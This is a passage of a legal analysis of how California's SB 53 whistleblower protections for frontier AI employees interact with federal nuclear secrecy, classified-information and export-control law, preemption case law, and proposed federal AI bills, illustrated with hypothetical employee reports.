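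The company has a better argument about its own rules. Section 1107.1 also bars a developer from having a policy or contract that "prevents" a covered employee from disclosing information to the Attorney General. But a company that the government has cleared to hold classified information must follow the security rules in 32 CFR Part 117, which also cover Restricted Data. It must keep that information from people without a clearance and a need to know, and it must have policies for disciplining employees who break the rules. Such a company cannot comply with both laws when an employee wants to send Restricted Data to uncleared state lawyers, so SB 53 has to give way on that point.

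It is less clear that federal law also overrides California's ban on retaliation. The federal rules call for appropriate discipline but let the company choose it. A California order forbidding any discipline would conflict with them, but an order to reinstate someone whom the company could have reprimanded instead of fired might not. A developer with no clearance to hold classified information has no duty under these rules to discipline anyone.

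### Where SB 53 already yields

The California Legislature wrote limits into the Act that reduce the number of conflicts a court would have to resolve. Most of these limits are in section 5 of SB 53, which is not part of the Labor Code, so an employee who looks up only section 1107.1 will not find them.

Under section 5(c), the Act does not "relieve any party from any duties or obligations imposed under other law". The employee in Report A therefore still has a federal duty to keep Restricted Data secret. The company might also argue that an employee who breaks that duty loses job protection. The clause doesn't quite support this, because even if the company may not fire the employee, the employee still has the duty and the federal government can still enforce it.

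Under section 5(e), the Act does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law". This adds little legally, since a preempted law has no effect anyway. But the phrase "to the extent", together with a clause that preserves the rest of the Act if a court strikes down part of it, makes an all-or-nothing ruling less likely. A judge could hold that no state may protect handing over Restricted Data, but that section 1107.1 still protects the accompanying email that described the danger.

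The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". Suppose a national laboratory uses a developer's model for authorized work on warheads, and an employee of the developer thinks this is too dangerous. SB 53 does not protect a report of that danger as a catastrophic risk. The exclusion does not affect Report A, because the danger there comes from the company's plan to release the model. The case is harder if a company builds a weapons-capable model solely for an agency. A court would have to decide whether the company's work is an activity of the federal government, and the employee could argue that the activity was not lawful.

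The Act also lets California's Office of Emergency Services defer to federal law on incident reporting by allowing developers to follow an equivalent federal rule instead of the state's. The Act has no similar arrangement for employees' whistleblower reports.

### A contract with a federal agency

Section 5(d), the most unusual of these limits, makes the Act inapplicable wherever it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of a frontier developer's contract with a federal agency or other federal body. A contract can therefore override part of a state statute even if no federal law requires the contract's terms.

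This matters because developers increasingly test models with the government. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a June 2026 White House executive order that set up a voluntary framework under which some developers share models with the government before release, for national security and cybersecurity assessment. Agencies that test whether a model can help with nuclear weapons will probably want to keep the results secret.

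How much protection an employee loses would depend on the contract's wording. A contract that only requires the developer to protect test results may not strictly conflict with SB 53, because the developer can comply through locked rooms and access controls. A contract that requires the developer to have each employee sign a promise not to disclose results to anyone outside the agency conflicts with the ban on contracts that prevent protected reports, but it would not require the developer to fire anyone. A term requiring the developer to remove from the project anyone who leaks results would conflict with the retaliation rule, but only for the removal. An employee dismissed from the company could still argue that the dismissal went beyond what the contract required.

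The Act does not define "strictly" or require the agency to have a good reason for its secrecy terms. A developer could even ask an agency for broad terms. A court could resist this by interpreting "strictly" narrowly, since section 5(b) calls for a liberal reading of the Act in line with its purposes. It is uncertain whether an unpaid, voluntary testing arrangement is a "contract". A developer's agreement with another company that holds the federal contract would not count, because the clause covers only contracts between a federal entity and the developer.

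Employees may also never have seen the contract that limits their rights. SB 53 requires developers to notify covered employees of their rights and responsibilities under section 1107.1, but it does not expressly require the notice to mention federal contracts.

### Nuclear whistleblowers in state court

The best precedent for the employee is the case of Vera English, a laboratory technician at a General Electric nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. She complained to managers and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that colleagues were not cleaning up radioactive spills. When nothing changed, she left some uranium contamination on a work table, marked it with red tape, and later pointed out to a supervisor that it was still there. The company accused her of knowingly failing to clean it up, moved her to other work and eventually dismissed her.

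English missed the deadline for filing a complaint under the federal law that protects nuclear whistleblowers. She then sued under North Carolina law for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The lower courts held that federal law preempted this claim, but in *English v. General Electric* (1990), the Supreme Court unanimously held that it did not.

General Electric's argument about the field had some support in *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Commission* (1983), where the Court had said that the federal government occupies the field of nuclear safety. But Justice Harry Blackmun wrote in *English* that a state law enters that field only if it has a "direct and substantial effect" on the radiation safety decisions of those who build or run nuclear facilities. A suit over the treatment of a whistleblower might make an employer more careful, but the Court found this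 effect too indirect.

The company also argued that the suit was an obstacle to the federal whistleblower law, because that law has short deadlines, does not generally allow punitive damages, and denies relief to workers who deliberately cause a violation. Blackmun rejected this argument because the possibility that a state remedy might tempt some workers to skip the federal process was too speculative a ground for preemption. In 1992 Congress added a provision that the federal law does not affect workers' rights under state law.

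The Supreme Court had already allowed a state remedy in a nuclear case, *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984). Karen Silkwood worked at a plutonium plant in Oklahoma and was contaminated with plutonium shortly before she died in a car crash. Her father sued the company under state law, and a jury awarded $10 million in punitive damages. Kerr-McGee argued that the award amounted to state regulation of nuclear safety. The Court ruled 5-4 that state law could provide punitive damages, because Congress had assumed that injured people would keep their state remedies and had accepted the resulting tension with federal regulation.

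These cases show that even the Atomic Energy Act, one of the most thoroughly federal statutes, leaves room for state claims against employers. But they support the sender of Report A less than they first appear to, because English's suit served the same goal as the safety rules she accused her employer of breaking, while a suit over Report A would protect someone for breaking the Act's secrecy rules. It would also affect the federal field more directly, because employees who know they will keep their jobs have less reason not to send Restricted Data.

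Blackmun also left open whether federal law preempts suits by workers who deliberately break safety rules. He wrote that even if Congress wanted to deny those workers every remedy, state as well as federal, preempting only their suits would be enough. A Labor Department judge had found that the plaintiff, English, was not one of those workers. The employee in Report A knowingly breaks the act, so the company could argue that *English* did not decide this kind of case. The employee would answer that the exclusion of deliberate violators is in a law for nuclear employers, which most AI companies are not, and that the 1992 amendment preserves state remedies even against those employers.

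### Foreign affairs and exports

The company would want a court to follow *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000). In 1996 Massachusetts largely stopped its agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions and gave the President power to tighten or lift them as Burma's government changed its behavior. The Supreme Court struck down the Massachusetts law as an obstacle to the federal sanctions law, because the state was punishing companies that Congress had chosen to leave alone and the President could not offer to end sanctions that a state would keep in force.

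*American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California disclosure law that required insurers to publish information about policies sold in Europe before and during the Nazi period. The Supreme Court held, by 5 votes to 4, that the law interfered with the President's agreements with foreign governments on compensation for Holocaust victims. In *Odebrecht Construction v. Florida Department of Transportation* (2013), a federal appeals court blocked a Florida law that denied public contracts to companies whose affiliates did business in Cuba.

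In all three cases, the state tried to affect dealings with particular foreign countries. SB 53 does not target any foreign country, and it does not forbid or require any export. Its effects abroad come only from what an employee chooses to attach to a report. *Crosby* is therefore a poor fit for Report A, where the recipient is an American state official.

This argument fits Report B better. The engineer's email sends controlled chip designs to a foreign national, and the Commerce Department can penalize both the engineer and the company for the release. The export system depends heavily on companies controlling their own staff. A state rule that stops a company from disciplining an engineer for an unlicensed export arguably weakens that control, and the company could argue that the rule is an obstacle to federal law. But the Commerce Department could still fine or prosecute the engineer,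 and the export statute does not expressly require companies to fire people. In the same statute, Congress expressly displaced state laws on foreign boycotts, at 50 U.S.C. 4842(c), but included no comparable clause for technology controls. That suggests it did not want to displace all state action that affects exports.

For secrets more generally, the closest case on an occupied field may be *Pennsylvania v. Nelson* (1956), in which the Supreme Court held that Pennsylvania could not prosecute a Communist for sedition against the United States because federal law had taken over that subject. A state that ran its own system for classifying federal secrets or punishing their disclosure would probably have the same problem, but SB 53 does neither. The Court has also become more skeptical of preemption arguments based on broad federal interests. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), it allowed a state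 to prosecute unauthorized immigrants for identity theft, and Justice Samuel Alito wrote that a possible effect on federal enforcement priorities was not enough for preemption.

### Protecting the job and excusing the crime

A state may limit what a private employer does to a worker, but it cannot give anyone permission to break a federal law. If California legalized sending Restricted Data to its Attorney General, federal prosecutors could ignore the state law. The Supreme Court similarly held in *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005) that Congress could ban medical marijuana that California allowed patients to grow and use.

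Marijuana cases are also the closest modern test of whether a state can protect the job of someone who has committed a federal crime. In *Emerald Steel Fabricators v. Bureau of Labor and Industries* (2010), Oregon's Supreme Court ruled against a worker who had lost his job over medical marijuana. It held that federal law preempted the state's authorization of his marijuana use, and that without a valid authorization he could not claim the state's job protection. Jeffrey Meyer, a federal judge in Connecticut, reached the opposite result in *Noffsinger v. SSC Niantic* (2017). A nursing home had withdrawn a job offer after a drug test, although state law forbade employers to reject medical marijuana patients. Meyer held that the federal drug law did not preempt the state rule because the federal law does not regulate whom companies may employ.

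SB 53 is more like Connecticut's rule, because it restrains frontier developers and does not purport to authorize any disclosure that federal law forbids. The comparison is imperfect, since a nursing home loses little if an employee uses marijuana at home, whereas the secrecy laws exist to keep the file inside the company. A judge who saw SB 53 as an incentive to disclose secrets might find *Emerald Steel* more persuasive.

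In *Salas v. Sierra Chemical* (2014), a worker who may have used someone else's Social Security number sued his employer under California's employment laws. The California Supreme Court held that federal immigration law did not preempt the suit, except for pay lost after the employer learned that the worker could not legally hold the job. A court could similarly allow a claim under SB 53 but remove one remedy. In Report A, federal law does not forbid the company to employ the sender, so there is less reason to remove back pay. There would be more reason if the job required access that the government had withdrawn.

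### What happens after Report A

SB 53 does not change the employee's criminal exposure, so the employee still faces the fine under section 2277 and the more serious threat of an Espionage Act charge. A California court could order the company to take the employee back, but that order would not be a defense in federal court.

Evidence that helps the employee's whistleblower claim can also help prosecutors in the criminal case. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public, so the company may argue that the model's answers were no more dangerous than published material. To rebut this, the employee would want to show that the answers contained something nobody could easily find. The stronger that evidence is, the easier it becomes for prosecutors to show that the outputs were secret and that the employee knew it.

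SB 53 lets the Attorney General's office forward the report to other state officials, but no state law could authorize them to receive Restricted Data. Section 2277 applies to former federal employees, so a state lawyer who was once a federal prosecutor could violate it by passing the report to a colleague without a security clearance.

Section 2277 also covers "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" Restricted Data, whether or not they have federal ties. State lawyers who open an unexpected email have not agreed to anything in advance, but they come much closer to a conspiracy if they reply asking for the remaining test outputs and know what these contain.

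The sensible course is to stop circulating the file, limit access to the copies already made, and ask the Department of Energy, which runs the Restricted Data system, how to transfer it. The covering letter can be shared more widely if it contains no secret details. The Attorney General could use it to question the company about its release plans or its published safety framework. SB 53 has no procedure for separating the letter from the file. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to restrict developers' confidential summaries of internal risks to staff with "a specific need to know", but it sets no such rule for employee reports at the Attorney General's office.

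If the state tried to use the file anyway, the Justice Department could ask a court for an injunction under 42 U.S.C. 2280. There is a partial precedent from 2006 and 2007, when officials in several states demanded information from telephone companies about their alleged help with National Security Agency surveillance, and the federal government sued to stop them. The government at first relied on general arguments about secrecy, and Judge Vaughn Walker, in San Francisco, refused to halt the state investigations. In 2008 Congress passed a law that expressly took away states' authority to conduct them, and Walker ruled for the government the following year.

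The job claim probably survives, at least in part. An impossibility argument is unlikely to defeat it unless the company has federal security duties that conflict with the order the employee wants. After *English*, it is difficult to argue that the Atomic Energy Act leaves no room for state employment law. The company's best argument is the narrower one that Congress would not want a state to reward a deliberate breach of nuclear secrecy, and the Supreme Court has not settled that question. A cautious judge could protect the employee's warning but not the attached outputs, and the parties would then have to argue over whether the warning or the outputs caused the firing.

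Even a valid claim may be hard to prove. The employee has to show reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, and the best evidence is the file that the court cannot discuss openly. The government could invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of a case when disclosure would endanger national security. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California dismissed a suit against a private company because of this privilege. The employee's chances would be better if colleagues could testify about the model's danger and the planned release without describing the weapon.

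### The executive order of December 2025

SB 53 also faces attempts to override it entirely, for reasons that have little to do with secrets. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order titled "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence." The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws that the department considered too burdensome, and called for White House advisers to draft a federal bill that would preempt state AI laws.

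The order cannot repeal SB 53. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not use a memorandum to make Texas set aside its own court rules, even to carry out the country's treaty obligations, because neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, likewise maintains that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, and it has contested every federal preemption move since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

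Courts could still agree with the task force in a particular case. The order suggests arguments based on interstate commerce and existing federal regulations, and it singles out state laws that compel developers to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment. Those arguments are stronger against SB 53's rules on what companies must publish than against its ban on retaliation.

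### The Great American AI Act and its successor

Congress, unlike the President, can override state AI laws, but it has been reluctant to do so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Representatives Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a narrower version in June 2026. Their discussion draft is 269 pages long, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

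Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would stop states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model." It would exempt generally applicable laws and rules on what happens after a model is deployed. The Future of Privacy Forum expects it to most affect laws about frontier development, such as SB 53.

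Section 121 is less certain to displace the whistleblower rules. Section 1107.1 applies only to frontier developers, so it isn't a law of general applicability. But it regulates how they treat employees, which is not obviously the same as regulating how they develop models. The exception for activities after deployment would not help the employee in Report A, who objects before the release. If section 121 did displace section 1107.1, the employee could still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, but only to report a violation of law.

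Section 113 of the draft would offer its own whistleblower protection, but it does not mention classified information, Restricted Data or export controls. It touches on secrecy only through its reference to the federal employees' law, which has exceptions for some secret information, and through the word "lawful". Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the section as protecting people "for lawfully reporting" a violation of federal AI law, which supports the narrow reading of "lawful". The draft does address secrets elsewhere, by letting developers redact their public safety documents to protect national security.

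A smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, has since replaced the draft. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on July 23, 2026, having developed it as part of the same framework, according to Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists no section on whistleblowers, but it includes SB 53 among the state laws the preemption clause targets.

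That clause, in section 9 of *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The disclosure and incident categories both refer to information provided "by a developer", so an employee's report does not fit easily into either, and California's ban on retaliation would probably survive. The bill would let the Commerce Secretary put secret details in a classified annex when telling Congress about an emergency order against a model, but section 9 has no comparable provision for employees.

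This preemption clause has no end date, unlike the one in the June draft. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), objects to that. He also objects to the clause taking effect immediately, even though the bill's system of private assessors would take years to build.

The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. Later that month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until the House passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI but thought regulation might not come quickly. Like the whistleblower bill, H.R. 9925 lapses if Congress does not pass it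 before January 3, 2027.

If the bill did pass as introduced, the sender of Report A could probably still claim protection for reporting a catastrophic risk. A colleague who reported a false safety statement or an unreported incident would have a weaker claim. SB 53 protects those reports because they reveal violations of its transparency chapter, and California could no longer enforce much of that chapter.

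## The view that most safety reports break no disclosure ban

The disputes over the word "lawful" and over preemption matter only when a report breaks a federal disclosure ban, and perhaps few reports about AI safety do. A typical report might contain emails about a release date, a summary of test results or a safety document that the sender thinks is false. Such material is seldom secret or export-controlled. Even an employee who attaches controlled technology may not break the law, because the export rules depend mainly on who receives it.

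This view is largely right about export law but wrong about classified information and Restricted Data. It also doesn't apply to the engineer in Report B, who sent chip designs to a foreign manager.

### How sharing a file becomes an export

According to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the EAR, the rules do not cover unclassified technology that is available to the public without restriction, for example in a library or on an open website. The rules also exclude the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish. Neither exclusion applies to chip designs that a company keeps to itself.

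Even if the EAR apply, the sender may not need a license. That depends on how the department's control list classifies the technology, which country it is going to, and sometimes who will use it and for what. Plenty of technology can legally be exported to most countries without a license.

Section 734.13 of the EAR defines an export to include sending technology out of the United States in any manner. The definition also covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which is called a deemed export. A foreign person is, broadly, someone who is not a U.S. citizen, a lawful permanent resident, a refugee or a person with asylum. The term also covers foreign companies and governments. The EAR treat a deemed export as going to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

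Under section 734.15, a release happens when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology or source code, or when someone exchanges it with them in speech or writing, such as by explaining a controlled design over lunch. But according to *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a June 2026 essay in the Harvard Law Review, BIS explained in 2016 that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. If a foreign colleague could open a shared folder but never does, there has probably been no release.

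The most helpful rule for whistleblowers is in section 734.18, which lists activities that are not exports. One of them is transferring technology from one person in the United States to another who is not a foreign person, whatever the recipient's job. The engineer in Report B would not have made an export by sending the designs to a U.S. citizen working for California's Attorney General in Sacramento. The same is true of sending them to a citizen at the Commerce Department or a neighbor who is a citizen.

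Because the EAR excludes published technology, an employee who posted unclassified chip designs on a public website could argue that the designs were no longer subject to the EAR, even though emailing them to one foreign colleague would have been a violation. A court might hold that a leak by someone with no right to publish the designs does not count as publication. Either way, neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect the public post.

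### The stricter rules for military data

The ITAR have a very similar structure. CustomsMobile's *Export*, a copy of section 120.50, covers the same two main kinds of export, which are sending technical data abroad and releasing it to a foreign person in the United States. CustomsMobile's *Release* also defines releases to include inspections that reveal technical data and spoken or written exchanges of it. According to eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a license requirement applies whether the sender discloses the data in person, by telephone or electronically. As under the EAR, giving the data to a U.S. person in the United States is not an export, according to eCFR's *Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports*.

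However, the two systems treat nationality differently. The ITAR treat a release as an export to every country where the recipient has ever held citizenship or now holds permanent residency. Suppose a colleague used to be a Chinese citizen and is now a French citizen working in California on a visa. Under the EAR, giving that colleague a file is an export to France. Under the ITAR, it is an export to France and China, and the State Department generally refuses to license exports of military technology to China.

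The ITAR are also stricter about public posting. According to the copy of part 120 on Lexaris, a legal database, unlimited public release puts technical data in the public domain only after the responsible government agency has approved the release. Data can also enter the public domain through other routes, such as bookstores and open conferences, but an employee cannot rely on a leak to a website to put it there.

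### Model weights and dangerous outputs

As of early December 2026, the weights of frontier models have no entry on the Commerce Department's export control list. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of a larger regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule, which it never enforced. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule on November 19. This removed the entry for weights, ECCN 4E091, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

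This supports the view that most safety reports are legal, but the department can impose a license requirement without changing the list. It can do so through an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. It sent one to Anthropic on June 12, 2026. According to Anthropic, the letter ordered it to suspend all access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models by any foreign national, including its own employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

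For those 18 days, an Anthropic employee who found a dangerous flaw in one of the models could not freely share the weights with a foreign colleague, although the control list had not changed. Rozenshtein, a law professor, considers weights the clearest fit for export control but warns that controlling them could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problems that worry the government.

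Using a model is less clearly an export. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that someone who sends a prompt and reads the answer never sees the weights, architecture or source code, so the company has not released them. The EAR's definition of a deemed export also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. According to the essay, direct access to weights is probably a release. If the essay is right, an employee can ordinarily ask a foreign colleague to reproduce a model's dangerous behavior by prompting it, but should be more careful about handing over the weights.

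Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answer might also count as technology if it contains information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as a tool for cyberattacks. Few people would dispute that showing someone an answer on a screen releases it to that person. The June letter targeted the models and did not mention individual outputs, so it left open whether outputs are controlled. But the evidence in a safety report is often a transcript of the model's worst answers, and on this theory a detailed transcript could be under export control even when the model is not.

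### Reports to government offices

The EAR and the ITAR both have exceptions for the federal government, but no exception is needed when the recipient is a U.S. citizen in the United States.

The Commerce Department's exception, in section 740.11 of the EAR, authorizes exports to a federal department or agency "solely for its official use" and, according to eCFR, to the agency's contractor support personnel. A whistleblower might need the exception to send a file to an American official at an embassy, or to a federal office where a foreign contractor will examine it. The exception is for the U.S. Government, so it would not cover a foreign expert on the staff of California's Attorney General. A congressional office probably does not count as a "department or agency".

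The State Department's exemption is narrower for private senders. Section 126.4 of the ITAR lets a person send technical data without a license to a federal agency "at its request", or to someone outside the federal government at an agency's written direction (eCFR, *Transfers by or for the United States Government*). An unsolicited report meets neither condition. An employee who needs the exemption could first describe the danger in general terms, then wait for the agency to ask for the file.

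Whistleblowers often don't know who will open a report once it reaches an office. If an American official receives a controlled file lawfully and later shows it to a foreign consultant, the official makes that release. The whistleblower could also violate the EAR if they knew it would happen, because the rules forbid causing or aiding a violation. Section 734.19 also requires authorization to give someone a password or other "access information" if the sender knows that this will release controlled technology without the required license.

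The location of a server can matter too. An engineer in San Francisco might email a citizen in Sacramento through a service that stores its messages in Ireland. Because sending technology abroad "in any manner" is an export, the stored copy could count as one, even if no foreign person reads it. Section 734.18 exempts unclassified technology that is encrypted end to end, if the encryption meets certain standards and the sender does not intentionally store the file in a country under a U.S. arms embargo, such as China. Ordinary email usually does not qualify, because the provider can read the messages. The ITAR have a similar exception, but the recipient must be someone who may lawfully have the data, and the sender must not be in an embargoed country.

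### Why citizenship is not enough for secrets

None of these rules makes it legal to disclose classified information or Restricted Data. The encryption exceptions cover only unclassified data, and a transfer that is not an export can still violate the Espionage Act or the Atomic Energy Act. The table compares the rules for someone in California who hands over an unencrypted file in person without a license or other special authorization.

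| Recipient | EAR technology that needs a license | ITAR technical data | Classified information or Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. citizen at a federal agency | No export | No export | Illegal unless the official has the right clearance and a need to know |
| U.S. citizen on the state Attorney General's staff | No export | No export | Same |
| Supervisor with a green card | No export | No export | Illegal in almost every case, since clearances normally go only to citizens |
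| Supervisor on a work visa, now a French citizen and formerly a Chinese one | Export to France | Export to France and China | Illegal |

Reports A and C therefore remain violations even if every recipient is an American citizen.

### Leaving out the controlled details

An employee can often describe a danger without disclosing controlled technology. Many entries on the Commerce Department's list cover only the technology "required" for a controlled item, meaning the technology peculiarly responsible for the item's controlled features. The ITAR similarly define technical data as information required for purposes such as designing, making or repairing a military item. They exclude "general system descriptions", according to Lexaris.

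The engineer in Report B could have told the manager that the chip does not reliably keep a model out of memory it has no permission to use, that a test had reproduced the failure twice, and that the company planned to install the chips the following month. The email could also have said where the design files were and which colleague was allowed to read them. These details would not help anyone build the chip, but they are enough for a manager to stop the installation and order an investigation.

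This can be harder with military items because the ITAR also restrict "defense services", which include helping a foreign person test or repair a military item. An engineer who explains to a foreign manager how to fix a flaw in a weapon may need the State Department's permission, even if the engineer shares no drawings.

Removing too much detail from a report can also weaken the employee's legal protection, because SB 53 requires the danger to be "specific and substantial." "Something is wrong with the new chip" might not qualify. The engineer needs to say precisely what could go wrong and how likely it is, without explaining how the circuit works. Those are usually separate pieces of information, so most reports can be specific enough for SB 53 without breaking a disclosure ban.

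If the manager disputes the danger by saying the test was faulty, the engineer may have no proof except the circuit layout. A summary cannot settle a disagreement about what the layout shows. The engineer would then need a qualified reviewer who is legally allowed to see the files, and a small company might not have one who is independent of the people under suspicion.

Summaries are much less useful for nuclear and intelligence secrets. Restricted Data covers information, not just documents, so paraphrasing a model's answer about a weapon does not make it legal to share. Even saying that an answer is correct could be Restricted Data if it confirms how a weapon works. In Report C, the theft itself may be secret. The employee could still complain that the company ignores security warnings in general, but that would be a different and weaker report.

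### The Roth case and the sender's state of mind

The best-known prosecution for sharing controlled data inside the United States was of J. Reece Roth, a plasma physicist at the University of Tennessee. Roth worked on an Air Force project to control the flight of drones with plasma devices. He gave two graduate students, one from China and one from Iran, access to ITAR-controlled technical data without a license. He also took project documents on a trip to China. The university's export control officer had warned him that the rules covered the work.

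A jury convicted Roth in 2008, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison. Some charges concerned the trip, but others concerned data he had shared with the students in Tennessee, so prosecutors sometimes bring charges over releases that never cross a border.

Roth argued on appeal that the government had to prove he knew the data was on the State Department's list of military items. A federal appeals court disagreed in *United States v. Roth* (2011), holding that a defendant acts willfully if they know their conduct is unlawful, whether or not they know which entry on the list applies. An employee who honestly believes a disclosure is legal therefore has a defense to the criminal charge, but one who has received clear warnings will have trouble using it.

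Roth shared the data to get research done, not to warn anyone. Prosecutors might hesitate to charge an engineer who was trying to prevent a disaster, and a jury might sympathize. But a good motive is not a defense under the export statutes, so the engineer would be relying on the discretion of prosecutors and jurors.

Discretion matters even more in civil cases, where the government does not have to prove that the violator knew of the violation, as the federal appeals court in Washington held in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The Commerce Department can also penalize the employer. In 2014 Intevac, a Silicon Valley manufacturer, agreed to pay $115,000 to settle allegations that included releasing controlled technology to a Russian employee. Companies have a reason to report their own violations, since the department treats voluntary disclosure as grounds for a lighter penalty. In the ITAR,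 the State Department likewise "strongly encourages" people to disclose possible violations. An engineer who discovers a mistake can also disclose it, and should ask the recipient to stop using the file. But the company may disclose it first, and its account will probably identify the engineer as the person who sent the email.

### What this means for Report B

The email in Report B was an unlicensed export, and the government exceptions do not apply to a private company's manager. Encrypting the attachment would not have helped, because the manager could decrypt it. If the manager never opened it, the engineer could cite BIS's statement that potential access is not a release. That defense is weak because section 734.13 also covers "otherwise transferring" technology and the engineer deliberately sent the file.

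Real cases like this may be uncommon. A foreign manager in charge of a chip project would normally have a license for the designs, because the job would be hard to do without one. The department has also exempted deemed exports from some of its controls on advanced chips. Ordinary emails between an engineer and a supervisor are therefore often legal, even when they are about controlled technology.

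Safety reports are riskier because they tend to leave the project team. An engineer who thinks the team is hiding a flaw will want to tell someone outside it, perhaps the head of safety or a board member, and the company may never have obtained a license for that person to see chip designs. SB 53's internal reporting rules add to this risk because someone who uses a large developer's anonymous channel may not know who will open the file. According to FindLaw, the developer must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except for any officer or director whom a report accuses. If one of the directors is a foreign national, the company could commit an export violation by circulating the full report. Storing controlled attachments separately and giving that director a summary would be safer.

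SB 53 thus protects the engineer for telling the manager about the flaw, but the EAR forbid sending that manager the designs as evidence. Sending the designs to an American lawyer in the Attorney General's office would not be an export, although most companies would prefer to hear about the flaw first. The engineer could also have reported it within the company to a covered employee who had authority to investigate and was a U.S. citizen or permanent resident, and SB 53 would have protected that report equally.

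The state law might help the engineer in a criminal case. An engineer who had read the developer's notice of employees' rights under SB 53 could argue that they thought the email was legal, despite knowing that the designs were export-controlled and the manager was foreign. If a jury believed this, the engineer would not have acted willfully. The defense would be much weaker if the company had also trained the engineer in export rules, and it would not prevent a civil penalty. Developers could avoid much of the confusion by adding to the notice a list of people who may lawfully receive controlled files, but SB 53 does not expressly require one.

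## The case for immunity on the trade secret model

Congress already grants immunity to whistleblowers who disclose trade secrets, meaning valuable business or technical information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It could extend that immunity to disclosures restricted by secrecy and export law, which would protect the engineer in Report B from a criminal conviction and a civil penalty.

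The existing immunity is in section 7 of the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 (DTSA), the law that lets companies sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets. The immunity covers criminal prosecution as well as lawsuits. According to GovInfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, stealing a trade secret can bring 10 years in prison, or 15 years and a $5 million fine if the thief knows that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

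### How the immunity works

18 U.S.C. 1833(b) shields individuals from criminal and civil liability under federal and state trade secret law for disclosing a trade secret to an attorney or to a federal, state or local government official. The official can hold any rank in any department. Before 2016, section 1833 covered only reports to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation", but Congress dropped that condition. The disclosure can also be indirect, so a lawyer can give the file to the government on the employee's behalf.

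The employee must make the disclosure in confidence and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". A suspicion is enough, and the suspected violation need not be the employer's, so an engineer who thinks a supplier has broken the law can also use the immunity.

The immunity also covers trade secrets in court papers filed under seal, where the public can't see them. An employee who sues over retaliation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case, but must file any document containing it under seal and may not otherwise disclose it without a court order.

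When employers sign a contract about confidential information with an employee, contractor or consultant, they must include notice of the immunity or refer to a policy on reporting violations. An employer that does neither can still sue, but it cannot recover attorney's fees or exemplary damages (extra damages meant to punish) from that worker under the DTSA. A federal court in Michigan applied this penalty in *Xoran Holdings v. Luick* (2017), according to IPWatchdog's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers* (2020).

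### Menell's trusted intermediaries

The idea came from Peter Menell, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He set it out in *Deterring Corporate Fraud from the Inside* (2016), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, while Congress was considering the trade secrets bill. Menell argued that regulators could have prevented the financial scandals of the 2000s if they had known what was happening inside the companies. But employees risked their careers by telling them, and companies were increasingly suing whistleblowers and their lawyers for breaking confidentiality agreements.

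Courts already excused some disclosures in the public interest, depending on what the information was, how the employee had obtained it and why the employee disclosed it. Employees could not predict the result, and Menell thought most of them had never heard of the exception. Even asking a lawyer was risky, because showing the lawyer the documents could break the employee's nondisclosure agreement.

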